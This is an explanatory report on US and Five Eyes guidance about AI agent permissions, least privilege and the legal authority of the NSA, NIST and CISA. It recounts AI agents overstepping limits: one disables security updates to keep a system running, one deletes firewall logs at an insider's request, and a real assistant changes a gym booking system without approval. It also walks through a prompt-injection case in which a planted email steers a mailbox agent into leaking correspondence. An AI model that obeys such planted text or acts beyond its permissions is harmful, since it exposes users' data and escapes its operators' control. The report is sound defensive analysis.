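# Government standards for AI security and agent permissions: the work of the NSA, NIST and their partners

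## AI agents, permissions and the principle of least privilege

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as an email account, a file store or a payment service, with limited human supervision. Because an agent acts on real accounts and data, its operator has to decide which ones it may access and what it may do with them. Computer security specialists have studied the same question for ordinary users and programs since at least the 1970s, and their best-known answer is the principle of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. In 2026 several US agencies began to publish documents that apply this principle to AI agents. As of December 2026, almost all of these documents are voluntary guidance or drafts.

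### The agencies and their new vocabulary

The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Department of Defense, intercepts foreign communications. According to TechTarget's *What is the NSA and how does it work?*, it also protects classified data and national security systems, which support intelligence and military work. Its authority to order security measures is largely limited to those systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), founded in 1901 and part of the Commerce Department, works on measurement and technical standards, including encryption standards, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and critical infrastructure operators defend their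 networks.

The NSA and NIST each run an AI centre, and both centres have changed their names. NIST's began as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. It had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by November 2026, when Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) appeared. The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center (AISC) is now the Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC). National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes a joint publication by SISC, CAISSI and CISA dated 16 October 2026.

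The new vocabulary comes from an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Trump signed on 29 September. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, according to the full text reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Trump explained the change by saying that the technology is "not artificial", as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports. Agencies need not change regulations, contracts or historical documents that they issued before the order. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition.

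For now, "SI" covers exactly what "artificial intelligence" covers in existing federal law, so the new term does not change the scope of any document, but it does make the documents harder to find. NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), has had that title since at least 30 September 2026, the day after the order. A NIST project that began in February with "Artificial Intelligence Agent" in its title now uses "SI Agent" instead.

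### How an agent acts

A language model produces text, and it becomes part of an agent when other software acts on that text. Suppose a user asks an agent to move a meeting to Thursday. The software sends the model the request and a list of available tools, with each tool's name, purpose and inputs. The model responds with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that might contain the name of a calendar function, the meeting's ID number and the new date. The calendar doesn't change until the software reads the call, connects to the calendar service under some account and makes the change. The service returns a confirmation or an error message, which the software adds to the model's input, and the model outputs either another call or a message that the task is finished. A long task can take hundreds of these rounds without anyone reading them.

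In this arrangement, the permissions belong to the account, not the model. The calendar service receives a request from an account and may be unable to tell whether a person clicked a button or a model proposed the change. The arrangement also provides a natural place for a check, after the model proposes an action and before the software executes it. A prompt instruction such as "never delete files" acts earlier, by making the model less likely to propose a deletion. If the account lacks permission to delete, the proposal fails whatever the model was told. NIST staff make the same distinction in design principles from October 2026, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises as separating what an agent may do from what it decides to try.

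Checking only an agent's final result can miss errors in the steps before it. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. An evaluator who looks only at the final booking may find it correct and count the task as solved, although the agent made a serious mistake on the way. Permission checks also apply to these intermediate steps.

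### Permissions, identity and tokens

Much of the vocabulary goes back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, two computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The paper defined a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading or writing. More fully, a permission is a right to perform a specific operation on a specific resource. For example, reading a mailbox and deleting messages from it are separate permissions.

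Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization determines what that party may do. For example, a calendar service first checks that a request really comes from an office manager's account, then checks whether that account may edit the meeting. The service can refuse the edit even after verifying the account.

Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "principal" for the entity that receives authorizations and is the unit of accountability in the system. When something goes wrong, the records lead back to a principal. If several people or programs share that principal, the records do not show which of them acted.

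Delegation means giving some of one's permissions to another party, as when the office manager lets an agent edit her calendar. Agents can also delegate to further agents, a harder case that NIST's project on agent identity covers. Delegation usually relies on an access token, a digital credential that specifies what its holder may do and until when. The manager approves the agent's access on a consent screen, the calendar service issues a token, and the agent's software presents that token with each request. The 1975 glossary describes an earlier form of the idea, the "capability", an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to an object. Many of today's tokens work for anyone who presents them, so a thief who copies one gets the agent's permissions until the token expires or the service revokes it.

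### Least privilege

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder included least privilege among eight design principles for protecting information. Under this principle, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder drew the eight principles from experience, because nobody had a complete method for building a large system without security flaws. The list was still being taught decades later. In *Principles*, Levchenko (2017) showed computer security students scans of the original pages.

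The two justify the rule mainly by saying that it limits the damage from an accident or error. They also say that unintended or improper uses of a privilege become less likely when fewer privileged programs interact, though they do not claim that the rule makes errors rarer in general. The rule also shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

Several of the other principles also matter for agents. Under "fail-safe defaults", a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in such a system usually causes a wrongful refusal, which someone reports, whereas a mistake in a system that permits anything not prohibited may let an improper request through unnoticed. "Complete mediation" requires checking every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the authority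 may have changed. "Separation of privilege" requires two keys instead of one, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. Requiring a person to approve an agent's payments is a modern example.

NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, sets out the principle of least privilege in control AC-6. As reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, AC-6 requires an organisation to allow only authorised access that is "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". This applies to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", a phrase that predates today's AI agents but describes them well. The accompanying discussion advises organisations to consider creating additional processes, roles and accounts where needed to achieve least privilege, which for an agent would mean having its own account. NIST assigns AC-6 to moderate-impact and high-impact systems. A control is binding only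 where a law, directive or contract requires an organisation to follow it.

FedRAMP's *Access Control*, a page of the federal programme that authorises cloud services for government use, sets out three numbered extensions of AC-6 from version 5.2.0 of the catalogue, including AC-6(2) and AC-6(8). AC-6(2) requires people with access to security functions to use an ordinary account for other work, so an administrator's agent that drafts letters should not run with administrator rights. AC-6(8) prevents chosen software from running at a higher privilege level than the user who runs it, and FedRAMP applies this to all software except what a provider explicitly documents. This limits an agent to its user's permissions, which can still be very broad.

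Let G be the set of permissions an agent holds and N the set its task needs. The excess, G \ N, is the set of permissions the agent holds but does not need. N \ G is the set it needs but lacks, and if this set is not empty, the task fails. Least privilege requires G = N, which means that both differences are empty.

Suppose the office manager's account reaches ten resources (three mailboxes, two calendars and five shared folders). She may read, write and delete on each, so the account holds 30 permissions. She asks an agent to read this week's messages in the project mailbox and to enter a review meeting in her calendar at a time she is free. The task needs three permissions, which are to read the project mailbox, to read her calendar and to write to her calendar. If the agent runs under her account, it has 27 excess permissions (8 to read, 9 to write and 10 to delete). A token that allows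 the agent only to read all three mailboxes and to read and write to her calendar holds 5 permissions, which reduces the excess to 2.

The calculation should also include time. If the work takes ten minutes but the token stays valid for 30 days, N is empty for the remaining 43,190 minutes, and all 5 permissions are excess throughout. One weakness of the count is that it treats permissions as equal, when the right to delete the payroll folder may matter more than the other 26 together.

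### Ways of deciding who may do what

Few organisations assign permissions one at a time. In role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as payroll clerk, and gives people the role. This is simple to run and audit. But a role covers a whole job, so an agent that receives its user's role has far more permissions than it needs for any one task.

Attribute-based access control replaces the fixed list with rules that the system evaluates at each request. A rule can refer to properties of the requester, the resource, the operation and the circumstances. For example, it might let an agent acting for a salesperson read a customer's record if the customer is assigned to that salesperson and the request comes during working hours. Such rules can fit permissions to a task much more closely than a fixed list can, but they depend on accurate attributes, and a large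 set of them is hard to review as a whole.

Zero trust concerns where and how often access is checked. Many organisations used to check users at the edge of the company network and trust whatever was already inside. NIST's SP 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), tells organisations to assume that an attacker may already be inside, and to make a least-privilege decision on each request wherever it comes from. One component makes the decision based on policy, identity and other signals, and another enforces it by opening or blocking the connection. This is close to complete mediation, applied to a whole organisation. An agent that passes the check on one request is checked again on the next. Each check establishes whether the account may take a particular action at that moment, but cannot by itself establish who prompted the action.

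### Why agents strain these ideas

An engineer can usually work out beforehand which permissions a conventional program needs. Payroll software, for example, reads the same tables and makes the same kind of payment every month. An agent that has to find out why a website is slow may need the server logs, the database or the network settings, depending on what it has just found. If the investigation could take any of five paths, and each path needs four permissions that the others do not, an operator who wants every path open must grant 20. A run that follows one path uses four of them and does not need the other 16. The operator could instead grant permissions step by step, but then the agent has to pause and ask, and a person who approves dozens of requests in an afternoon may well stop reading them.

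NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes agents very broadly, as software systems "that use data and algorithms to autonomously perform tasks". It singles out a more specific risk, that of giving agents access to diverse data sets, tools and applications. That same access makes agents useful, so every cut in G makes an agent somewhat less useful, and operators are always tempted to leave G large.

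The quickest way to set up an agent is to let it work under its user's account or a shared team account. Biometric Update points out that with shared or borrowed credentials, nobody can tell what acted, for whom and with what authority. In the 1975 paper's terms, the person and the agent have become one principal. If an agent using an office manager's account deletes a file, the log shows her name, just as it would if she had deleted the file herself.

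The greatest difficulty is that the text an agent reads can redirect it. Conventional software keeps instructions separate from data when it works as intended. But a language model receives the user's request, fetched messages and tool results as one body of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker puts instructions in something the model will read, and the model follows them. In the office manager's case, anyone who knows the address of the project mailbox can try it. A stranger sends an ordinary enquiry and adds, further down, an instruction for any AI assistant to forward all correspondence about prices to an outside address. The agent fetches the week's messages, and the model mistakes the instruction for part of its task and proposes the corresponding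 tool call. The stranger has never had access to the mailbox or stolen a password or token.

Security specialists knew this pattern long before language models. Norm Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988, using the example of a compiler (a program that translates source code into something a computer can run). The compiler had permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing data. A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

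Neither authentication nor authorization would have stopped Hardy's compiler, since it was the real compiler and was allowed to write there. The same is true of the agent in the mailbox. Least privilege helps by limiting what the trick can achieve. The agent can send the correspondence out if it has the manager's full account, but with the narrow token any attempt to send mail fails.

But the stranger's message could tell the agent to paste the correspondence into the description of the review meeting and invite the outside address. This requires only permission to read the project mailbox and write to the calendar. The task needs both, so the attack would work even if the agent had no excess permissions.

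Hardy's remedy was to tie each request to the authority of whoever made it. If the user had been required to give the compiler a capability for the output file, the compiler could not have written to the billing file on that user's behalf. This is difficult to apply to agents, because by the time the model proposes an action, the manager's instructions and the stranger's are mixed together in the same text, and the software that executes the call may not be able to tell which of them it came from. In Biometric Update's summary of the NIST principles, least privilege is therefore one part of the defence against a confused deputy. The other parts are delegation, a separation between policy and the agent's own choices, and access decisions that follow fixed rules rather than a model's judgement.

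## What the NSA can require and what it only recommends

As of December 2026, no publicly known NSA rule sets binding limits on what an AI agent may access or do. The NSA's publications on agents are advice, which even defence companies may ignore unless a contract requires them to follow it. The agency can impose requirements only on national security systems. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave most of the power to write standing rules for those systems to an interagency committee. A binding rule on agent permissions is therefore more likely to come from that committee, or from the Pentagon's contracts, than from the NSA alone.

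### Authority over national security systems

The NSA's director is also the National Manager for national security systems. Federal law defines these systems mainly by their use. They include systems for intelligence activities, military command and weapons, along with systems that hold classified information. Civilian agencies own some of them, so the National Manager's work extends beyond the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

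Until 2026 the National Manager's powers came largely from two presidential documents, National Security Directive 42 of 1990 and National Security Memorandum 8 of January 2022. The second, the White House's *Improving the Cybersecurity of National Security, Department of Defense, and Intelligence Community* (2022), required national security systems to match or exceed the protections that an earlier order had set for other federal systems. Pub K Group's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* reports that the memorandum also allowed the NSA to issue binding operational directives, which are orders on security measures that agencies must carry out.

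President Trump revoked both documents on 12 June 2026 and replaced them with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). It gives the main rule-making power to the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS). The committee's four members are the NSA director and one chief information officer each from the Pentagon, the intelligence community and the Office of Management and Budget. A National Security Council staff member chairs it. The committee issues directives and standards for all national security systems, and the agencies that own or operate those systems must comply.

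The NSA director can still act alone in an emergency. If a known or reasonably suspected threat puts national security systems at substantial risk, the director may order an agency to take "any lawful action" in operating an affected system, including one that a contractor runs for the agency. The director also sets minimum standards for encryption, but can set requirements for the equipment that separates networks of different classification levels only through the committee.

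If attackers found a flaw in the software that connects AI agents to file stores on classified networks, the director could order agencies to revoke the agents' access tokens that same day. A permanent rule requiring every agent to have its own account, with only the permissions its current task needs, would normally have to go through the committee. The NSA would have a good deal of influence over the result because it advises the committee on technical matters and staffs its permanent secretariat.

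NSPM-12 also gave the committee 90 days, until 10 September 2026, to decide which of the National Manager's existing binding operational directives to keep and to write their requirements into its own directives. The NSA must then rescind the originals, except for emergency directives. A requirement that an agency knew as an NSA rule may therefore now be a committee rule with much the same content.

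CISA has the corresponding power over other civilian government systems. An executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required CISA to issue binding operational directives within 30 days to speed up the defence of those systems. Neither agency's directives apply to a private company's own systems.

Under the same order, the NSA director uses a classified set of tests to determine which commercial AI models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. It mentions AI agents only in its section on crime, which directs the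 Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including agents, to access computers and data illegally.

### The AI rules due in autumn 2026

A week before he signed NSPM-12, Trump issued a memorandum on AI in military and intelligence work, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the CNSS and the director of the Office of Management and Budget until 3 September to issue a policy on the use of AI in national security systems. The NSA director, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October to develop a joint strategy that sets baseline AI security practices. The NSA also had until then to help produce standard methods for testing AI systems.

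If the government has written a binding rule on agent permissions, it is most likely in one of these documents, but the public may not see it. White House officials review the baseline practices and the testing methods before publication, and the testing methods may be classified. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex.

The public text contains no rule on permissions. Its closest requirement is that AI systems be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it when needed. An operator could satisfy that definition by watching an agent closely and stopping it when something goes wrong, and still give it far more access than its task requires. Least privilege would prevent some of those errors from having any effect.

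### From the AI Security Center to the Super Intelligence Security Center

The NSA's AI Security Center writes much of the agency's advice in this field. General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's outgoing director, announced it on 28 September 2023, according to Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). An NSA study had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security problem, according to an account reproduced in Schneier's *NSA AI Security Center*. The centre brought together the agency's existing work on AI security. It was to develop best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks for national security agencies and the defence industry, according to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*. Nakasone said it would work with American companies, national laboratories, universities,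 other parts of government and selected foreign partners.

The centre belongs to the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the part of the agency that works with industry. The NSA says the Collaboration Center uses these partnerships to counter foreign threats to national security systems, the Pentagon and defence companies. The centre has no general power to give companies orders, and it also has a practical reason to advise them instead, because it depends on their willingness to share information.

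Congress wrote the centre into law in the intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2025. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, describes two statutory functions, both of which consist of advice and support. The centre develops guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence" techniques (ways of attacking or defeating AI systems), and it promotes secure use of AI among defence companies and the managers of national security systems.

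The centre is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, but the statute still uses its original name because the September executive order covers only non-statutory material, as MeriTalk reports.

### What the NSA has published

Most of the NSA's main AI security publications from 2024 to 2026 are cybersecurity information sheets, which give recommendations to the people who run computer systems. An automatically generated security briefing from Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) describes the earliest of them as baseline practice that the government may revise because it predates NSPM-11. ExecutiveGov (2026) covers the guidance on data security and cyber hygiene and an advisory about attacks on industrial equipment. *NSA Urges Stronger Security Measures for Model Context Protocol Deployments* (Jamison, 2026) reports on the sheet about that protocol, which connects AI applications to tools.

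| Date | Publication | Issued with | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK | Baseline security for organisations that run AI systems |
| 2025 | Guidance on AI data security | International partners | Protection of the data used to develop, test and operate AI |
| 30 April 2026 | *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | Australia (lead), CISA, Canada, New Zealand and the UK | Risks and safeguards for organisations that adopt agents |
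| 20 May 2026 | Information sheet on the Model Context Protocol | None named | Security of connections between AI applications and tools |
| August 2026 | Advisory on attacks against Siemens industrial controllers | Other agencies | Attackers' use of AI-generated scripts |
| Late summer 2026 | *Best Practices for Cyber Hygiene* | None named | Basic network defence against attackers who use AI |
| 16 October 2026 | Practices for training and testing agents | CAISSI and CISA | Security while developers train and test agents |

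Only three of these, all from 2026, concern agents directly. The others deal with AI systems in general or with attackers who use AI. The cyber hygiene sheet, for example, recommends network inventories, prompt security updates and multifactor authentication, which requires users to prove their identity in more than one way. These measures protect an organisation from a hostile agent outside its network, but they don't determine what its own agents may do.

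The April announcement shows that such documents are recommendations. The NSA (2026) lists over-privileged agents as a risk because they make a single compromise more damaging. It then says that organisations using agents, including those in the defence sector, "are encouraged to review this guidance" and adopt its measures. The announcement sets no deadline for doing so and no penalty for organisations that don't.

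### What Congress has asked for

In 2025 Senators Mark Kelly and Todd Young proposed that Congress require the NSA to write an AI security playbook. Their bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, would require the agency's AI centre to identify vulnerabilities in advanced AI and its supply chains and to set out strategies for defending it. According to SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook*, the bill was mostly about foreign spies and dishonest insiders who might steal model weights, the numerical parameters produced by training a model.

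Much of the idea became law in a different form. The defence act for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, includes that year's intelligence authorization act. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (reproduced by AGORA, 2025) requires the NSA director to develop security guidance to protect AI technologies from theft by hostile states. The director must identify vulnerabilities, find the points in the supply chain where an adversary could steal or sabotage AI, and describe ways to detect attacks and recover from them. These tasks are close to those in the Kelly and Young bill, although the word "playbook" does not appear.

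Section 6601 requires the NSA to write guidance but doesn't require companies to follow it. The director "shall publish" the guidance and "may update" it, with no deadline for either. The director also chooses which agencies, researchers and companies receive it and whether to classify it. No public document is known to be this guidance, though a classified version could exist without public notice. The April 2026 guidance doesn't meet this requirement because it is for organisations that use agents, whereas section 6601 is mainly about protecting advanced AI from foreign governments.

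The U.S. Congress can also write rules itself. The table of contents of its *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) lists section 6604, a ban on using products of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek on intelligence community systems. None of the act's AI security provisions discussed here sets a comparable limit on agents' permissions.

The act gives the Pentagon more specific duties than it gives the NSA. Section 1512, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) reproduces, required the Secretary of Defense to put a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity into effect within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The policy must address several kinds of attack, including prompt injection, and cover testing, auditing, monitoring and staff training. A report to Congress on how well the department's existing practices work was due by 31 August. It must also examine commercial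 products that manage AI systems' access and monitor their behaviour while they run. This requirement comes close to agent permissions, but it obliges the department only to study such products, not to use them.

Bills for fiscal 2027 could add to these requirements. The House defence bill, passed on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, would set up a Pentagon programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would create a department-wide "ecosystem" for deploying AI agents (MeriTalk, *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*). Senators failed to open debate on it in July, and in mid-October *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared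 a House text with a committee text. The Senate Intelligence Committee's separate bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), reached the Senate calendar on 20 May.

### How advice becomes an obligation

Voluntary guidance becomes obligatory when someone with authority over an organisation, or over its income, adopts it as a requirement. NIST cannot give orders to an intelligence agency, but NSPM-12 makes all relevant NIST standards the minimum for national security systems unless the CNSS decides otherwise. The CNSS may also adapt NIST's baselines, which are ready-made selections of security controls.

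This probably means that least privilege is already required of some AI agents in government. NIST's baselines include the least-privilege control, AC-6, for all but low-impact systems, and an agent working in a classified mailbox seems to be one of the processes it covers. Unless the committee has exempted the system, its owner must be able to justify the agent's permissions, as with any other software. However, AC-6 leaves the owner to decide how much access a task needs. It doesn't specify whether an agent may use its user's account or how long its token may last.

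Contracts place similar obligations on private companies. NIST's SP 800-171 recommends security requirements, including least privilege, for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. The Pentagon made these requirements part of its contracts through its purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), and contractors had to implement them by the end of 2017. For years the Pentagon largely relied on contractors' own statements that they complied. It later introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which a company may need to pass an assessment, in some cases by an outside assessor, before it can win a contract. The requirements apply to the systems that hold the information, so a contractor that lets an agent work on those systems has to consider the agent's access as well.

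Congress wants the Pentagon to use the same route for AI. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires. The framework should draw on NIST's SP 800 series and extend the certification scheme as far as feasible. The secretary must then amend the DFARS, or take similar action, to require contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department to follow the framework. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of national security systems.

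The framework must cover insider threats, tampering, data poisoning (the corruption of training data), theft and continuous monitoring. Agent permissions are not on the list, although the Pentagon could include them under several of these headings. The secretary must also weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. The only deadline, 16 June 2026, was for a progress update to Congress. The act sets no date for the framework or the contract rules, so the Pentagon could take a long time to create binding requirements without missing a deadline.

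Suppose the NSA recommends a separate account for every agent. Contractors may ignore this at first. But if the Pentagon copies the recommendation into its framework and a DFARS clause requires contractors to follow that framework, separate accounts become a condition of new contracts that contain the clause. An assessor might then check a list of a contractor's agents against its account records. A contractor whose agents all share an administrator's account could lose the contract, even though the NSA still has no power over the contractor.

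The government also has a reason to rely on contracts, because it depends on commercial AI. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, points out that national security agencies use AI infrastructure they do not own. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, he writes that the United States is among the largest customers of a technology it did not design and cannot replicate. A customer of that size can set conditions in contracts that it would struggle to impose by regulation, but its dependence also makes it harder to leave a supplier.

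NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no supplier can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agency heads must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they may grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects those policies to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). A clause on disabling and changing systems would limit the supplier's permissions over an AI system, but it would not settle what an agent may do with the government's files.

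## The six-agency guidance of April 2026 on adopting AI agents

The NSA's broadest advice on agents is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) led the work and wrote the document with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. These five countries form the "Five Eyes" intelligence partnership, and this is their first cybersecurity guidance specifically on AI agents, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*. As of December 2026, it remains voluntary. In a closing disclaimer, the agencies describe the material as general and accept no liability for losses from relying on it.

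The NSA announced the guidance on 30 April, and ASD's ACSC (2026) and CISA (2026) dated their announcements 1 May. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published a web edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), on 21 July and last changed it on 10 September. The web edition's introduction is worded slightly differently but gives the same main advice.

### Readers, length and definition

The agencies wrote the 30-page document for government, critical infrastructure and industry. They concentrate on agents built on large language models. The document has 108 recommendations in four parts, on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, and another 14 on preparing for future risks. An appendix lists 18 ordinary security measures for organisations to take before they introduce agents.

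The design part is mainly for developers, the development part for developers and vendors, and the other two for vendors and operators. The advice on permissions is spread across the document, so it is easy to miss. A company that buys an agent and reads only the two parts for operators will find ten measures under "Privileges and authentication". It won't find the advice on separate identities, which is in the design part, or the advice against letting agents change their own privileges, which is in the development part under third-party components. The clearest instructions on how long access should last are in the appendix.

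The agencies define an agentic AI system as one or more agents that rely on an AI model, such as a large language model, to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions. Unlike an ordinary language model, such a system works towards loosely specified goals, acts autonomously and makes long-term plans. Some systems also create sub-agents to handle parts of a task. The agencies list permissions, or "action and execution privileges", among an agent's key attributes. They would class a chatbot that only drafts a reply for a person to send as generative AI rather than agentic AI.

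### Low-risk tasks as a limit or a starting point

The agencies' main advice, given in the introduction, is that organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They should also consider other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* summarised this as advice to use agents only where strictly necessary. That goes further than the text, because the agencies accept that agents can automate repetitive, well-defined, low-risk tasks.

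Taken literally, "only" rules out agents for any sensitive task, but the rest of the guidance is less strict. The agencies recommend "beginning with" clearly defined low-risk tasks in their conclusion, and increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases in the part on deployment. They also advise on approving high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took any. Britain's NCSC told organisations to "start small" in its summary of the guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

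In the design part, the agencies recommend mechanisms that prevent an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving into higher-risk work by itself, which may reconcile these passages. On this reading, an operator may extend an agent's duties after evaluating it, but the agent may not extend its own. The agencies probably intend this, although they don't say so explicitly. They also don't define "low-risk". They ask organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and let them set the threshold.

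### The five classes of risk

ASD's ACSC and its partners divide the risks into five classes and illustrate each with an invented scenario.

Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when someone steals its identity. In the agencies' example, an organisation uses an agent to approve procurement and message vendors. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alert because the log attributes the actions to a trusted agent. The agencies identify this as a confused deputy. A simpler case of excess access is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, not just its user's.

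Design and configuration risks come from how the system is built and set up. For example, a customer-support agent sorts tickets and looks up accounts. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on stored authorization decisions and can use account-management functions that should require a new check each time. Poor separation between agents then lets the attacker reach the billing and refund agents. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder advised against reusing the result of an earlier authorization check in this way.

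Behaviour risks include misread instructions, unwanted shortcuts and deception, and can arise with or without an attacker. The main example is an agent that installs software updates and can write to any part of the file system on company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group. Permissions matter as much as behaviour in this scenario, since an agent without write access to the logs could not have deleted them.

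The agencies also describe a case with no attacker, in which an agent with the goal of maximising a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. The Australian centre later placed a real incident in the same category, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). An AI assistant changed a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change.

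Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services, and can cause failures that no single bug explains. In the example, planning, retrieval and execution agents delegate tasks to each other with few checks. A small flaw makes them replan repeatedly and pass unclear subtasks around until the system runs short of resources. Some agents produce false results, which others accept as true. One agent then selects a malicious or badly configured tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system, compromises another agent and gains access to sensitive documents.

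Accountability risks arise when investigators cannot establish what caused an action. For example, several agents, each with a limited scope, might work together to approve payments or update records. If something goes wrong, fragmented logs and the agents' opaque reasoning make it hard to tell which component or design choice was responsible.

That example also shows a drawback of the agencies' advice to use separate agents for different functions. Narrow agents can each do less damage, but investigators have a longer chain of decisions to reconstruct. Separating the agents may not contain the risk either, because, as Parisel (2026) points out in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, permissions that look harmless one at a time can be dangerous together. For example, an agent with no access to sensitive data may have the authority to approve another agent's access to it, and a review of individual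 permissions could miss this. The agencies recommend analysing how all the parts of a system interact, but they address this advice to security practitioners and researchers and do not make it part of a routine permission review.

### Recommendations on permissions

The agencies want every agent to have a distinct identity with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. The operator should keep a trusted registry that links each identity to its authorised roles, periodically compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or key not listed. When agents communicate with each other or with services, both sides should prove their identity. Separate identities solve the problem of shared accounts and limit the effects of a stolen key, because no other agent uses that key.

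The agencies recommend giving agents the minimum privileges for the task, at the narrowest possible level. In the appendix, they advise limiting access to the resources, operations and timeframes needed, adjusting privileges for each subtask, and revoking elevated rights as soon as the subtask ends. Elsewhere, they recommend role-based management, with roles such as "Reader" for agents that retrieve information and "Actuator" for those that act. But even a narrow role stays the same from one subtask to the next, so roles alone cannot meet the appendix's standard.

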